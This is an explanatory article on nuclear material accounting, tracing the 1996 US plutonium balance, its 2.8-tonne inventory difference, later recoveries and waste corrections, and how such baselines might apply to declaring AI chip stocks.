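# Honest errors in national inventories: the 1996 US plutonium balance and a first count of AI chips

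## What is an inventory difference, and why does an honest account have one?

An inventory difference is the gap between the amount of a material in an owner's records and the amount the owner measures. The term comes from nuclear accounting. Governments and plant operators keep running accounts of their uranium and plutonium, and periodically check them against the material itself. The two figures rarely match exactly. In 1996 the US Department of Energy, which owns the plutonium made for American nuclear weapons, published a plutonium account covering fifty years, with an accumulated difference of 2.8 tonnes.

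### Declarations and baselines

In a declaration, a state tells other states, an inspectorate or the public what it holds and where. Most states have promised by treaty never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they must report the amount and location of all nuclear material on their territory (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then check the reports on site. The declaration gives them something definite to test. An inspector who finds forty kilograms of plutonium in a store learns little without knowing whether the state reported forty or fifty.

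The first declaration under an agreement is the baseline against which inspectors check all later changes. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) calls it the "initial report". The state must send it within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and the first accounting period begins the day after the date of the report. If the baseline is five kilograms too high, the first accurate count afterwards will come up five kilograms short, even though nobody has taken anything.

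A historical declaration accounts for past production, use, loss and disposal as well as present stock. The United States published one for its plutonium in 1996, although no treaty required it. The Department of Energy wrote it for the public and also hoped it would encourage other nations to release similar figures.

Inspectors concentrate on the material because, as Baker notes, obtaining weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are comparatively simple. They track it by weight because a bomb needs a certain mass. For plutonium, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity" of 8 kg, roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a weapon. Weight is also the only unit that works throughout a plant, where plutonium can be in acid solution, oxide powder, metal, scrap or a film on contaminated laundry, and where operators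 constantly split and merge batches.

States report grams of contained plutonium, excluding the oxygen in an oxide powder and the can that holds it. An ordinary scale cannot measure this directly, so an operator typically weighs the powder, takes a sample, has a laboratory measure what fraction of the sample is plutonium, and multiplies the powder's weight by that fraction. Each step introduces a small error.

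### The balance

The accounting itself is simple arithmetic. US regulations set it out in the eCFR's *§ 74.4 Definitions* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of its federal regulations), and in plain words it runs:

Book inventory = opening stock + receipts − removals

Inventory difference = book inventory − physical inventory

The book inventory is what should be present according to the records, and the physical inventory is what people find by counting or measuring. Receipts include material that a site makes or takes in, and removals include shipments, waste and releases to the environment. A national account must also subtract plutonium that has decayed or been consumed in reactors or weapons tests.

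Waste has its own category, the normal operating loss, which covers material that staff knowingly discard and take off the books at a measured or estimated amount. The Department of Energy's *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the 1996 account, lists old piping and shoe covers among its examples. These losses count as ordinary removals, so they do not affect the inventory difference if they are recorded correctly.

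Before 1978 the Department called an inventory difference "material unaccounted for" (MUF), as the IAEA and most countries still do. Some older American MUF figures also included normal operating losses, so they do not always measure the same thing as today's inventory differences.

An invented plant shows how the sum works over two years (all figures in kilograms of plutonium):

| | First year | Second year |
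|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100.0 | 84.4 |
| Receipts | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Removals | 55.0 | 60.0 |
| Book inventory | 85.0 | 74.4 |
| Physical inventory | 84.4 | 74.7 |
| Inventory difference | +0.6 | −0.3 |

In the first year the staff find 0.6 kg less than the records show, a positive difference. Suppose the 0.6 kg is dust that has settled in the ventilation ducts. Accountants use the term holdup for plutonium left inside pipes, tanks, ducts and gloveboxes (sealed cabinets with built-in gloves), where it is hard to measure. In the second year the staff clean the ducts and recover half of the dust, so they find 0.3 kg more than the records show. Both years show a difference even though no plutonium has been secretly removed or created.

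The second year opens at the measured 84.4 kg rather than the book figure of 85.0 kg, because the count replaces the book figure after each physical inventory. The difference goes into a separate running tally. Over the two years the tally comes to +0.3 kg, which is the dust still in the ducts. A national inventory difference is the same kind of tally, summed over many sites and years, with gains offsetting some of the losses.

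### Why the two figures differ

The Department of Energy lists holdup first among the explanations for its own inventory differences, followed by waste in which plutonium is thinly mixed with other substances, unmeasured spills, and recording and rounding errors. Much of the rest is measurement uncertainty, where it matters a good deal whether the errors are random or biased.

Random errors partly cancel when measurements are added, because some are too high and others too low. If a scale is typically wrong by 10 grams in either direction and is used to weigh 100 drums, the typical error in the total is about 100 grams, not 1,000. This is because the typical error in the total grows with the square root of the number of weighings when the errors are independent.

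A bias shifts every measurement in the same direction. If the scale always reads 10 grams high, the total for 100 drums is 1,000 grams too high, and for 10,000 drums it is 100 kg too high, against about 1 kg for the random error. Taking more weighings does not remove the bias. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), the remedy is to measure reference standards of known content and correct for any bias found, though some unknown bias usually remains. Calculations can also be biased. For example, reactor operators can use the power a reactor has generated to calculate how much plutonium it has made. If that calculation runs one per cent high, the records gain plutonium every year that never existed, and later counts will fail to find it.

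The IAEA distinguishes slips, such as a miscopied digit, from measurement error. Slips can be of any size, and statistical estimates of a scale's accuracy don't account for them.

Even good measurement has some uncertainty. The IAEA expects operators to close a balance with an uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 0.5 per cent at a plant that fabricates plutonium fuel, 1 per cent at one that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and 25 per cent at a separate waste store. These values are based on experience in the 1970s.

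All of this concerns bulk accounting, the measurement of loose material such as powder or solution. Item accounting deals with separate identifiable objects, such as sealed fuel assemblies in a storage pool, and the operator mainly counts them and checks their identities. *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting*, a plain-language guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, says a process plant should expect a difference other than zero, positive or negative. At a site that holds only items, any difference is a serious problem, because either an item is missing or the bookkeeping is inadequate. Even a correct item count confirms only the number of containers. The weight on each label comes from an earlier measurement or calculation and includes any error made then.

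### Gap, error and concealment

Discussions of missing plutonium often confuse inventory differences, errors and concealment. Anyone with the accounts can calculate the inventory difference. An error in the declared total is the amount by which that total differs from what actually exists. Nobody can calculate this error from the accounts, because the true amount is unknown. Concealment means that somebody knows the declaration is false and wants others to believe it.

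An inventory difference can exist even when the declared stock is right. Suppose an operator buried five kilograms of plutonium in waste years ago but recorded only three. The books are now two kilograms too high, so the next inventory will come up two kilograms short. The count of what is in the store is still accurate, as is a declaration based on it, because the error is in the old waste record. The Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012), an update of the 1996 account, gives understated waste of this kind as the apparent explanation for a large part of the remaining US difference.

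Concealing a removal of material may or may not leave a gap in the account. The IAEA describes a method in which the culprit removes material, keeps truthful records, and lets the loss appear in the inventory difference, expecting measurement uncertainty to be large enough to hide it. In another method, the culprit empties some containers and leaves them on the books as full. The operator's account then balances, and only an inspector who measures the containers can discover the shortfall.

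The inventory difference is therefore weak evidence for or against intentional wrongdoing. According to the IAEA's handbook, a difference does not in itself indicate diversion, the agency's word for removing material for a forbidden use. It is an estimate of how much material might have been available for diversion. The NRC says that even a difference of zero does not rule out loss or theft. Regulators set alarm thresholds above which an operator must investigate, but a difference below the threshold does not rule out diversion.

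### Accounts that balance and are still wrong

The easiest way to get a difference of zero is to calculate one entry from the others. For example, a plant might take in 50 kg of plutonium and ship 49 kg as product. Because the waste is hard to measure, the operator records it as the remaining 1 kg. The difference is then 50 − 49 − 1 = 0, and it would still be zero if half of that last kilogram were stuck in the ducts or had left the site.

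Calculating an entry by difference removes the only test that the balance provides, so the definitions require measurement. In the US regulations "removals" means measured quantities, and the IAEA accepts a discard only if the operator has measured it or estimated it from measurements. The shortcut is most tempting for waste, which is the hardest thing to measure. Waste is also a convenient place to cheat, and a fraudulent estimate can look the same on paper as a lazy one. The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for entries, such as discards and nuclear losses, that a state could adjust to produce any difference it liked if no inspector verified them.

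A shared bias has a similar effect. If every instrument on a site reads one per cent high, the opening stock, receipts, removals and final count are all one per cent too high, and the balance closes as closely as before, even though the declared 100 kg is really about 99 kg. A bias shows up in the inventory difference only when it affects some terms of the equation more than others.

The largest errors may come from a site that is missing from the accounts. A forgotten laboratory store appears in neither the book inventory nor the physical inventory, so omitting it does not change the difference between them. Inspectors distinguish correctness, which means that the declared figures are right, from completeness, which means that everything that should be declared has been. For years the IAEA's system centred on declared facilities and, by Baker's account, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared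 ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. In 1993 the agency began a programme to improve its checks on completeness, which led in 1997 to a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The undeclared facilities were left out deliberately, but an honest omission would not show up in the inventory difference either.

An inventory total also depends on what is counted. *DOE Facilities*, another chapter of the Department of Energy's 1996 account, leaves plutonium in waste tanks, settling ponds and burial grounds out of the declared American stock of 99.5 tonnes. This is a stated rule, not an error, but a reader who overlooked it would underestimate how much plutonium there was.

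### A baseline for AI chips

An AI chip baseline would be a state's first declaration, under an agreement, of the number, types and data centre locations of the specialised processors it holds for training and running AI models. Chips vary widely in computing power, so a total would need a common unit such as the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. In 2023, Baker considered how nuclear inspection methods might apply to large-scale AI training under a hypothetical agreement. Researchers have since drafted such agreements, but as of December 2026 no state appears to have made a baseline declaration under any treaty. The balance equation would apply unchanged, with purchases among the receipts and exports and scrapped chips among the removals. Because chips are separate objects, the rule for items would also apply, so the difference should be zero and any other result would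 need an explanation.

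## What did the 1996 US plutonium balance count, and what was left over?

The American plutonium account applies the balance equation to a whole country over fifty years. It resulted from a change in secrecy policy under Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's Secretary of Energy. The government had classified almost everything about atomic energy in the 1940s, and the size of the plutonium stock was still secret when the Cold War ended. O'Leary wanted to release any information that would not endanger national security or help other countries build weapons, because the public needed such figures to hold the Department of Energy accountable.

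The Department of Energy released the figures in stages. In December 1993 O'Leary released the plutonium stocks at eight locations, which totalled 33.5 tonnes. At a press conference on 27 June 1994 she announced 119 further declassification decisions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DOE Hears Calls for Openness Loud and Clear*. The Department also released the national inventory difference that day, 2,735.8 kg. In February 1996 it added the largest part of the stock, the 66.1 tonnes in nuclear weapons and at Pantex, the Texas plant that dismantles warheads. It published the full account at the same time in *Plutonium: The First 50 Years*.

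The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, put the plutonium stock at 98.3 tonnes in *U.S. Inventories of Nuclear Weapons and Weapon-Usable Fissile Material* (1995), a few months before the Department announced 99.5. This was only a partial check, since NRDC used the Department's own figures for production, tests and the inventory difference. NRDC had to estimate the plutonium received from Britain, and its figure was 4.1 tonnes, compared with the 5.4 the Department later gave.

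### The records behind the account

Almost all the data came from the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System, the government's computerised ledger for nuclear material. Staff typically enter hundreds of thousands of plutonium transactions a year. The system dates from the late 1960s, so for earlier years the Department of Energy relied on paper records going back to the early 1940s. Its staff acknowledged that many of these records survive only as summaries, particularly for the years before 1969, and nobody can use summaries to recheck the individual weighings. Some tables in the account therefore give a single total for everything before that year.

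Inventory differences had been partly public for almost twenty years by 1996. The Department of Energy's predecessor published its historical figures in August 1977, and updates followed until 1992, at first every six months. The Department's *Semi-Annual Report on Strategic Special Nuclear Material Inventory Differences* (1978) gives each site's difference in kilograms and a one-line explanation, but leaves out two weapons factories whose figures were still classified. One was Rocky Flats in Colorado, which turned out to have one of the two largest plutonium differences in the country.

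The early figures also changed. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, noticed that the 1977 numbers did not match those officials had formally given to it and to Congress. GAO's *Reconciliation of Special Nuclear Material Unaccounted For* (1978) traces most of the change to reclassification. The Department had removed items that did not belong under "material unaccounted for" and had separated low-enriched from highly enriched uranium. GAO said the changes raised questions about the data's reliability and showed how imprecise this kind of accounting was. The Department kept adjusting old figures to a common definition for years, so the 1996 total partly reflects later decisions about what to count.

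### The balance, line by line

The account covers plutonium that the Department owned, including what the armed forces held. It leaves out plutonium belonging to electricity companies, and two special types recorded separately in the ledger.

| | Tonnes of plutonium |
|---|---|
| Made in production reactors | 103.4 |
| Made in other government reactors | 0.6 |
| From US civilian industry | 1.7 |
| From foreign countries | 5.7 |
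| **Total acquired, 1944 to September 1994** | **111.4** |
| Nuclear tests and wartime use | 3.4 |
| Waste (normal operating losses) | 3.4 |
| Inventory difference | 2.8 |
| Fission and transmutation | 1.2 |
| To foreign countries | 0.7 |
| Decay and other removals | 0.4 |
| To US civilian industry | 0.1 |
| **Total removed** | **12.0** |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
| **Stock on 30 September 1994** | **99.5** |

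Fourteen production reactors made nearly all of the plutonium. According to the Department of Energy's *Plutonium Acquisitions*, nine reactors at Hanford in Washington State made 67.4 tonnes and five at Savannah River in South Carolina made 36.1 tonnes. Britain supplied 5.4 tonnes in exchange for highly enriched uranium and a few kilograms of tritium, a form of hydrogen used in weapons. Electricity companies sold the government another 0.9 tonnes for $10.4 million.

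Production, at 103.4 tonnes, is by far the largest line, so a small percentage error in it matters more than a large one elsewhere. An error of one per cent would be about a tonne. Operators first calculated how much plutonium a reactor had made, and chemical plants later measured how much they recovered from the fuel. The Department of Energy's notes show that it sometimes corrected earlier production figures to reflect the difference, which removed the error from the production line before it could appear as an inventory difference. The Department also had a contractor check the Hanford total. Westinghouse Hanford Company's *Plutonium and tritium produced in the Hanford Site production reactors* describes how staff added up the accounting records, calculated production separately from the heat the reactors had generated, and then worked to resolve any disagreement.

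The 3.4 tonnes removed for tests and war cover 1,030 nuclear tests and the wartime detonations. "Fission and transmutation" is plutonium that experimental reactors burned as fuel or that scientists turned into other materials. Most of the exports went to western Europe and Japan for reactor research. The decay line is almost entirely plutonium-241, half of which turns into the element americium in about 14 years.

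An outsider can recalculate the decay figure. Cochran (1996) did so in *U.S. Inventories of Nuclear Weapons and Weapon-Usable Fissile Material*, which revised NRDC's estimates after the official release, and got 346 kg, compared with the Department's 0.4 tonnes. He counted only plutonium from the government's own reactors, which may explain the lower result. He also found minor errors and uncertainties elsewhere, which the Department acknowledged and was trying to correct. For example, when he asked three sites about the used fuel they had received from industry, some of their answers differed slightly from the published table.

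The balance lists the inventory difference among the removals, although nobody recorded removing that amount. The June 1994 figure of 2,735.8 kg would round to 2.7 tonnes, not the reported 2.8, so the update to September 1994 must have raised it by at least 14 kg.

### The last tenth of a tonne, and the 2.5 per cent

Subtracting 12.0 from 111.4 gives 99.4 tonnes, but the Department declared 99.5. It attributed the 0.1 tonne difference to rounding and to transactions that were still secret, including exchanges of plutonium with foreign governments under military agreements. The account also left out losses by the Department of Defense.

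Rounding alone could produce a mismatch of this size, because each line can be off by as much as 50 kg. The secret transactions could also have been much larger than 0.1 tonne, since a balance shows only their net effect. If two tonnes came in and two tonnes went out, the sum would not change. Cochran guessed that Britain had sent up to three tonnes in the 1980s for blending into weapon-grade plutonium, and that the United States had kept less than 100 kg of it.

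The inventory difference is often quoted as 2.5 per cent, which is 2.8 tonnes divided by the 111.4 tonnes of plutonium the government acquired in all. The Department's 2012 update calls this a share of total production, which is slightly wrong because the 111.4 tonnes include plutonium from industry and abroad. The difference is 2.7 per cent of what the production reactors made.

### Where the difference arose

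Two sites accounted for most of it. Hanford made plutonium and separated it from used fuel, and Rocky Flats shaped it into weapon parts. In 2009, by the Department of Energy's figures, Hanford had a difference of 1.1 tonnes after recovering 0.1 since 1994, and Rocky Flats had 0.9 after recovering 0.3. Adding the recoveries back gives the approximate position in 1994:

| Site | Inventory difference in 1994 (tonnes, approximate) |
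|---|---|
| Hanford | 1.2 |
| Rocky Flats | 1.2 |
| All other sites together | 0.4 |

Savannah River, which is in the last row, made more than half as much plutonium as Hanford, but its difference was at most about a third of Hanford's. It started almost a decade later, after the years when methods were crudest.

Most of the missing plutonium was suitable for bombs. NRDC divided the June 1994 figure into about 2.5 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium and 0.25 tonnes of a less pure grade used mainly as reactor fuel.

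### Seven explanations

In 1996, the Department of Energy briefly listed seven explanations for inventory differences. It gave no examples, but the half-yearly reports and GAO's work provide them for most of the seven.

1. Holdup is hard to measure. In 1977 staff at Hanford used new gamma-ray and neutron detectors on equipment in more than 40 glovebox enclosures, which they could not sample without taking them apart. They found 35.9 kg of plutonium that had not been in the physical inventory, as the Department of Energy reported the next year.
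2. Plutonium comes mixed with many different substances, and an instrument that works well on one may do badly on another. Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, put its 1977 difference down partly to the many measurements it had to make of complex residues.
3. Repeated measurements of the same thing vary. A development laboratory at Hanford reported a difference of 0.9 kg, made up of small disagreements between one inventory and the next.
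4. For some material, such as fuel still in a reactor, no adequate instrument existed. Savannah River recorded a gain of 11.7 kg in 1977 after comparing its production calculations with what it had actually recovered. At an Idaho plant, the records had assumed that certain uranium fuel produced no plutonium at all.
5. Plutonium in waste is thinly spread and difficult to measure. Rocky Flats came up short in June 1980, and the following month's inventory showed a gain that offset the shortage. GAO's *Alleged Missing Nuclear Material From DOE's Rocky Flats Weapons Production Plant* (1980) explains that staff had measured some material badly and later found more in waste drums and processing moulds.
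6. Some spills go unmeasured. If staff pump spilled solution into a tank and measure it, they can write it off as an accidental loss, a category that came to only 4.5 kg in fifty years. If they don't measure it, the plutonium stays on the books and the next inventory comes up short.
7. People make mistakes in recording, reporting and rounding. Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois had a difference of 13.5 kg in its uranium account in 1977. Part of it came from shipments that the sender and the receiver had measured differently, which the laboratory had wrongly booked as normal operating losses.

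NRDC's table seems to contain a mistake of the last kind. Its two grades of missing plutonium add up to 2,753.8 kg, but the total beside them is 2,735.8 kg. The difference is 18 kg, and a multiple of nine is the usual sign of two neighbouring digits being swapped.

At Hanford and Rocky Flats, people found plutonium, so at least that much had not left the site. The Savannah River gain shows only that the calculations had been wrong. None of these cases involved close to a tonne, and the Department did not say how much of the 2.8 tonnes each cause explained. The 2.8 tonnes is what remained after finds like the one at Hanford had reduced the running total.

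Random error can't account for much of it either. The government acquired about 2.2 tonnes of plutonium a year on average. If each year's balance was typically wrong by 5 per cent, or 110 kg, independent errors would typically add up to about 0.8 tonnes over fifty years. That 5 per cent is five times the uncertainty the IAEA expects at a plant that separates plutonium. Sites handled the same plutonium more than once, but even four separate handlings would only double the 0.8 tonnes. A total of 2.8 tonnes therefore suggests that the differences tended to fall in the same direction year after year. Possible causes include holdup that nobody cleaned out, waste recorded at too low a weight, production calculated too high and repeated theft.

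### Do the age and location of the gap point to measurement?

The Department of Energy gave two reasons for attributing the difference mainly to measurement error. First, 68 per cent of the difference, or about 1.9 tonnes, arose before the late 1960s, when reactor calculations and instruments were less accurate. Second, the contractors that handled the most plutonium had the largest differences.

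The Department did not compare the difference per tonne handled in each period, and its argument from age needs that comparison. A clear fall in the rate would support its explanation. The figure of 68 per cent is not evidence of better instruments if the country also made about two-thirds of its plutonium before the late 1960s, because the difference would then have simply grown in step with production. This is quite possible, since six of the fourteen production reactors had closed by the end of 1968, and all but one of Hanford's nine had closed by early 1971.

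Even a fall would be partly consistent with theft, because controls improved along with instruments. The Department said that measurement accuracy had limited its early accounting controls. Private companies that handled government plutonium had no specific federal accounting rules until 1967. Before then, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear programme, relied on the companies' financial liability for losses and on severe criminal penalties. But most of the plutonium was on government sites with guards and security clearances from the start.

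The argument from throughput (the amount of material a site processes) has a similar weakness. A site that processes more plutonium will make larger measurement errors in total, but it also gives a dishonest employee more chances to steal some and a larger error to hide the theft in. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing And The Problems Of Safeguarding*, a review of federal plants that separate plutonium from used fuel, concluded that someone could divert enough for a weapon and go undetected for a long time. The Department of Energy's *Semi-Annual Report on Strategic Special Nuclear Material Inventory Differences* (1980) uses the ratio of a difference to the stock as a measure of whether the difference is acceptable. By that standard, a loss of a few kilograms that would stand out at a small laboratory could pass unnoticed at a large plant.

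The size of the gap is better evidence for the Department's view than either argument. A thief needs several kilograms of plutonium for a bomb, and taking tonnes would mean stealing repeatedly from guarded sites over decades without being caught. Measurement biases also tend to grow with the amount a site handles, whereas a thief has no reason to take a fixed percentage. Hanford's difference was about 1.8 per cent of what its reactors made, and Savannah River's was no more than about 1.1 per cent. These rates are close enough to look like ordinary plant losses and errors, though two sites are too few to be sure.

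But this reasoning works only for the bulk of the 2.8 tonnes. If measurement and waste explained 99 per cent of it, the remaining 28 kg would still be more than three times the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium.

### What the Department said about theft

The Department of Energy wrote in 1996 that even a small inventory difference could be due to theft, and that it and its contractors had always investigated and resolved every difference. A few lines later it described a narrower practice of analysing and explaining any missing items and "significant" differences, meaning those outside statistical control limits. If necessary, the Department and its contractors stopped an operation until they had an explanation. They also looked for break-ins or suspicious acts by employees around the same time, and considered theft less likely if they found none. The law required them to tell the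 FBI at once of any evidence of theft. According to the Department, no incident involving the laws against stealing such material had occurred by 1996.

Earlier reports from 1978 and 1980 both say that accounting statistics alone cannot show with certainty that no theft has occurred. The Department therefore relied on its accounts together with guards, access controls and the absence of any physical sign of an attempt. The 1978 report concludes that nobody had stolen a "significant amount" during the half-year it covers, while the 1980 report concludes that there was no theft at all. The 1980 conclusion is harder to support, because a small theft that left no physical trace would not show up in either the accounts or the physical evidence.

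There was also an earlier reason to doubt official assurances on this subject. On 8 August 1977, four days after the historical inventory differences were first published, a House subcommittee held a hearing that touched on the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), a private company suspected of having lost weapons uranium to diversion. The Department of Energy's *August 8, 1977 NUMEC-Related Congressional Hearing* (1979), a memo by its deputy inspector general, found evidence that testimony about what officials knew of an intelligence agency's views on the alleged diversion may have been deliberately inaccurate. That finding is a reason to give more weight to plutonium that people later found than to statements that none was stolen, although NUMEC was a uranium case at a private company and is not evidence that anyone took plutonium from Hanford or Rocky Flats.

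## Where did the missing plutonium turn out to be?

Workers later found some of the missing plutonium in old plant buildings. The Department of Energy came to believe that much of the rest had left in waste, in larger amounts than the records showed. By September 2009 the inventory difference had fallen from 2.8 tonnes to 2.4. A further correction, which the Department had calculated but not yet applied, would reduce it to about 1.6.

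### Two totals for the same waste

An appendix to the 1996 account already contained a clue, because the U.S. Department of Energy gave two figures there for the plutonium in its waste, 3.4 tonnes and 3.9 tonnes. The first figure was the normal operating losses in the balance. The second came from separate waste accounts, which sites began keeping in the early 1970s for health and environmental purposes. The Department had designed its ledger to guard against theft, so nobody had needed to make the two totals agree.

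About 0.1 tonnes of the disagreement was plutonium in waste from outside the Department, including waste from the Navy and two private fuel factories in Tennessee and Oklahoma. This plutonium was in the Department's waste, but the Department had never written it off as a loss of its own.

The other 0.4 tonnes was at Hanford. In 1974 the site's estimate of the plutonium in its waste came out 0.4 tonnes higher than the amount it had written off. The Department said that staff might have reported some of the waste twice, or that plutonium might have gone into the waste without anyone writing it off, in which case it had probably shown up as an inventory difference. The site's records were not enough to tell which had happened, although further analysis supported the higher waste figure. If the plutonium was never written off, almost a third of Hanford's inventory difference had been in the Department's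 own waste accounts for twenty years.

The two sets of figures had agreed closely since 1974, so the problem lay in the early decades. The Department of Energy wrote in the main text of the 1996 account that inventory differences accounted for some of the plutonium in its waste, but it did not say how much.

### What workers found when the plants closed

Rocky Flats finished its cleanup in 2005, and Hanford was emptying many of its old buildings at the time. In its 2012 update, the Department of Energy attributed the recovery of 0.3 tonnes of plutonium at Rocky Flats and 0.1 tonnes at Hanford to this work. Hanford's inventory difference fell from 1,266 kg to 1,134 kg.

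These recoveries are the best evidence about any part of the gap, because people physically had the material, but they account for only 14 per cent of the original 2.8 tonnes.

The update also brought the whole balance forward by fifteen years (all figures in tonnes):

| | 1994 | 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total acquired since 1944 | 111.4 | 111.7 | +0.3 |
| Discarded to waste | 3.4 | 7.8 | +4.4 |
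| Other recorded removals | 5.8 | 6.2 | +0.4 |
| Inventory difference | 2.8 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| **Stock** | **99.5** | **95.4** | **−4.1** |

The update appears to swap two figures in its "other recorded removals". For the years up to 1994, its table lists 0.1 tonnes going to foreign countries and 0.7 to US industry, while the 1996 account has these the other way round. The 1996 version is almost certainly right, because in it the Department of Energy broke down about 750 kg of exports by destination, with about 575 kg going to five countries in the European Atomic Energy Community, 114 kg to Japan, 34 kg to Britain and roughly 27 kg to everyone else. The swap does not change the total, so checking that the balance adds up would not reveal it. The corresponding lines for plutonium received from abroad and from industry match in the two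 reports.

### The waste buried in Idaho

The largest correction concerns waste that Rocky Flats sent between 1954 and 1970 to a government laboratory in Idaho, where workers buried it. Idaho National Engineering Laboratory's *A Comprehensive Inventory of Radiological and Nonradiological Contaminants in Waste* (1995) lists sludge, air filters, rags, glovebox gloves, graphite moulds and old lathes among the contents. In the years of those shipments, staff had no good way to measure how much plutonium a container of such things held.

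The Department's books recorded 332.5 kg of plutonium in this waste. The 2012 update raised the figure to 1,101.2 kg. A selection of years shows how the correction varied (weights in kilograms):

| Fiscal year | Original figure | Revised figure | Original as a share of revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 6% |
| 1960 | 4.4 | 70.3 | 6% |
| 1963 | 8.6 | 101.8 | 8% |
| 1966 | 31.9 | 153.2 | 21% |
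| 1967 | 72.0 | 58.9 | 122% |
| 1968 | 68.1 | 25.5 | 267% |
| 1970 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 41% |
| **All 17 years** | **332.5** | **1,101.2** | **30%** |

If the revised figures are right, the original records included only about 8 per cent of the plutonium in the waste up to 1963, and almost half from 1964 onwards. The revision lowered the figures for 1967 and 1968 but raised them for each of the other fifteen years, so the errors did not come close to cancelling out.

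The revised figures are calculations rather than measurements of excavated waste. To assess health risks at the burial site, the Idaho laboratory compiled its inventory from shipping records, reports, interviews with former employees and engineering calculations. Its best estimate for the Rocky Flats plutonium was 1,102 kg, with an upper bound of 1,455 kg.

The estimate also may not be fully independent of the inventory difference. According to *Evaluation of Rocky Flats Plant stored plutonium inventory*, a related study of waste that Idaho stored above ground, analysts based the revised figures for the buried waste on Rocky Flats' inventory difference records. They seem to have started from the plutonium missing at the plant and worked out how much of it had probably gone to Idaho. If so, the revised waste figure is partly calculated from the other entries, like that of the plant that records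 whatever is left over as waste, and it is bound to explain much of the inventory difference.

Such a method might also explain the two downward revisions, for which the Department gave no reason. If Rocky Flats found more plutonium than its books showed in 1967 and 1968, analysts who added each year's inventory difference to its recorded waste would have got a lower waste figure for those years.

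Plutonium later recovered at Rocky Flats gives the estimate some support. The plant had an inventory difference of about 1.2 tonnes in 1994. The 1995 study in effect assigned about 0.8 tonnes of that to the Idaho waste, which left 0.4 tonnes elsewhere. Over the next ten years, workers recovered 0.3 tonnes from the plant. If the study had assigned all 1.2 tonnes to Idaho, the recovery would have contradicted it. The upper bound of 1,455 kg fits less well. It would mean that Idaho held 1.1 tonnes of unrecorded plutonium, and adding the 0.3 tonnes recovered at the plant would bring the total to 1.4 tonnes, more than the original difference.

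The Idaho study came out in August 1995. The Department's plutonium account, published six months later, still used the old total of 332.5 kg. The higher figure did not appear in the public balance sheet until 2012.

### A correction still to be made

Even when the Department raised its estimate of the plutonium in Idaho's waste by 769 kg, it left the inventory difference at 2.4 tonnes. It explained that the increase in waste would be offset by an equal decrease in Rocky Flats' share of the difference. Carrying the correction through would raise discards to waste from 7.8 to about 8.6 tonnes and lower the inventory difference from 2.4 to about 1.6 tonnes. The declared stock would stay at 95.4 tonnes, because this plutonium left the stock decades ago.

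A reader could easily subtract the same plutonium twice. Just after describing the 769 kg, the Department wrote that "another 0.8 MT" of the Rocky Flats difference should come from understated waste shipments to Idaho. The 0.8 tonnes and the 769 kg appear to be the same plutonium, because Rocky Flats had only 0.9 tonnes left to explain, too little for two separate corrections of 0.8 tonnes.

### Waste that was never missing

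Between 1994 and 2009 the Department's estimate of all the plutonium in its waste rose from 3.9 to 9.7 tonnes. The increase of 5.8 tonnes is about twice the original inventory difference, and it is tempting to conclude that the Department had found all of the missing plutonium and more. Most of the increase had nothing to do with the gap:

| Reason for the increase | Tonnes | Could it explain missing plutonium? |
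|---|---|---|
| Residues moved from stock to waste | 4.4 | No, they were on the books |
| Rocky Flats waste buried in Idaho | 0.8 | Yes |
| New estimates for Hanford's waste tanks | 0.4 | Possibly |
| A commercial burial site at Hanford | 0.1 | Very little |
| Other sites | 0.1 | Unclear |

The 4.4 tonnes were in residues, the impure leftovers of plutonium processing. During the Cold War, plants kept residues whenever extracting the plutonium cost less than making more in a reactor. After the government cut its arsenal, it no longer needed them. It reclassified them as waste and sent most of them to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, which opened in 1999 deep in a salt bed in New Mexico. Rocky Flats supplied 3.4 of the 4.4 tonnes. The Department of Energy had counted these residues in its stock all along. *Progress in Reducing the Nuclear Threat*, by Allender, Koenig and Davies, lists 3.1 tonnes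 of residues at Rocky Flats in a breakdown of the stock figures released in the 1990s.

The commercial burial site at Hanford accounts for almost none of the missing plutonium either. Only 22 kg of the 143 kg of plutonium there came from the government, according to the government's ledger, and the rest was never in the national balance.

### Alvarez's 12.7 tonnes

In July 2010, two years before the official update, Robert Alvarez published a much higher, unofficial estimate of the plutonium the weapons programme had discarded, about 12.7 tonnes. Alvarez had been a senior policy adviser at the Department of Energy from 1993 to 1999 and later worked at the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank in Washington. *Plutonium Wastes from the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (Alvarez, 2011) gives the full calculation, which adds up figures from inventories and environmental studies of individual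 sites, most of them the Department's own.

His total is 3.0 tonnes above the official one. To compare them site by site, the official figures below include the waste that each site had already shipped to New Mexico (in tonnes):

| Site | Alvarez | Department of Energy, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Rocky Flats | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Idaho | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Savannah River | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Los Alamos | 0.8 | 0.8 |
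| Other sites | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **12.7** | **9.7** |

Hanford and Idaho account for most of the disagreement. At Hanford, Alvarez counted almost 2.0 tonnes in solid waste that the Department planned to send to New Mexico, while the official total for the corresponding categories is about 0.9 tonnes. He may have included plutonium that Hanford expected to discard but had not yet taken off its books. At Idaho, he counted 771 kg in granulated waste from reprocessing reactor fuel, compared with the 72 kg he gave for 1996. The Department's total for Idaho changed by almost exactly the Rocky Flats correction minus the waste shipped out, so the Department apparently did not accept this increase.

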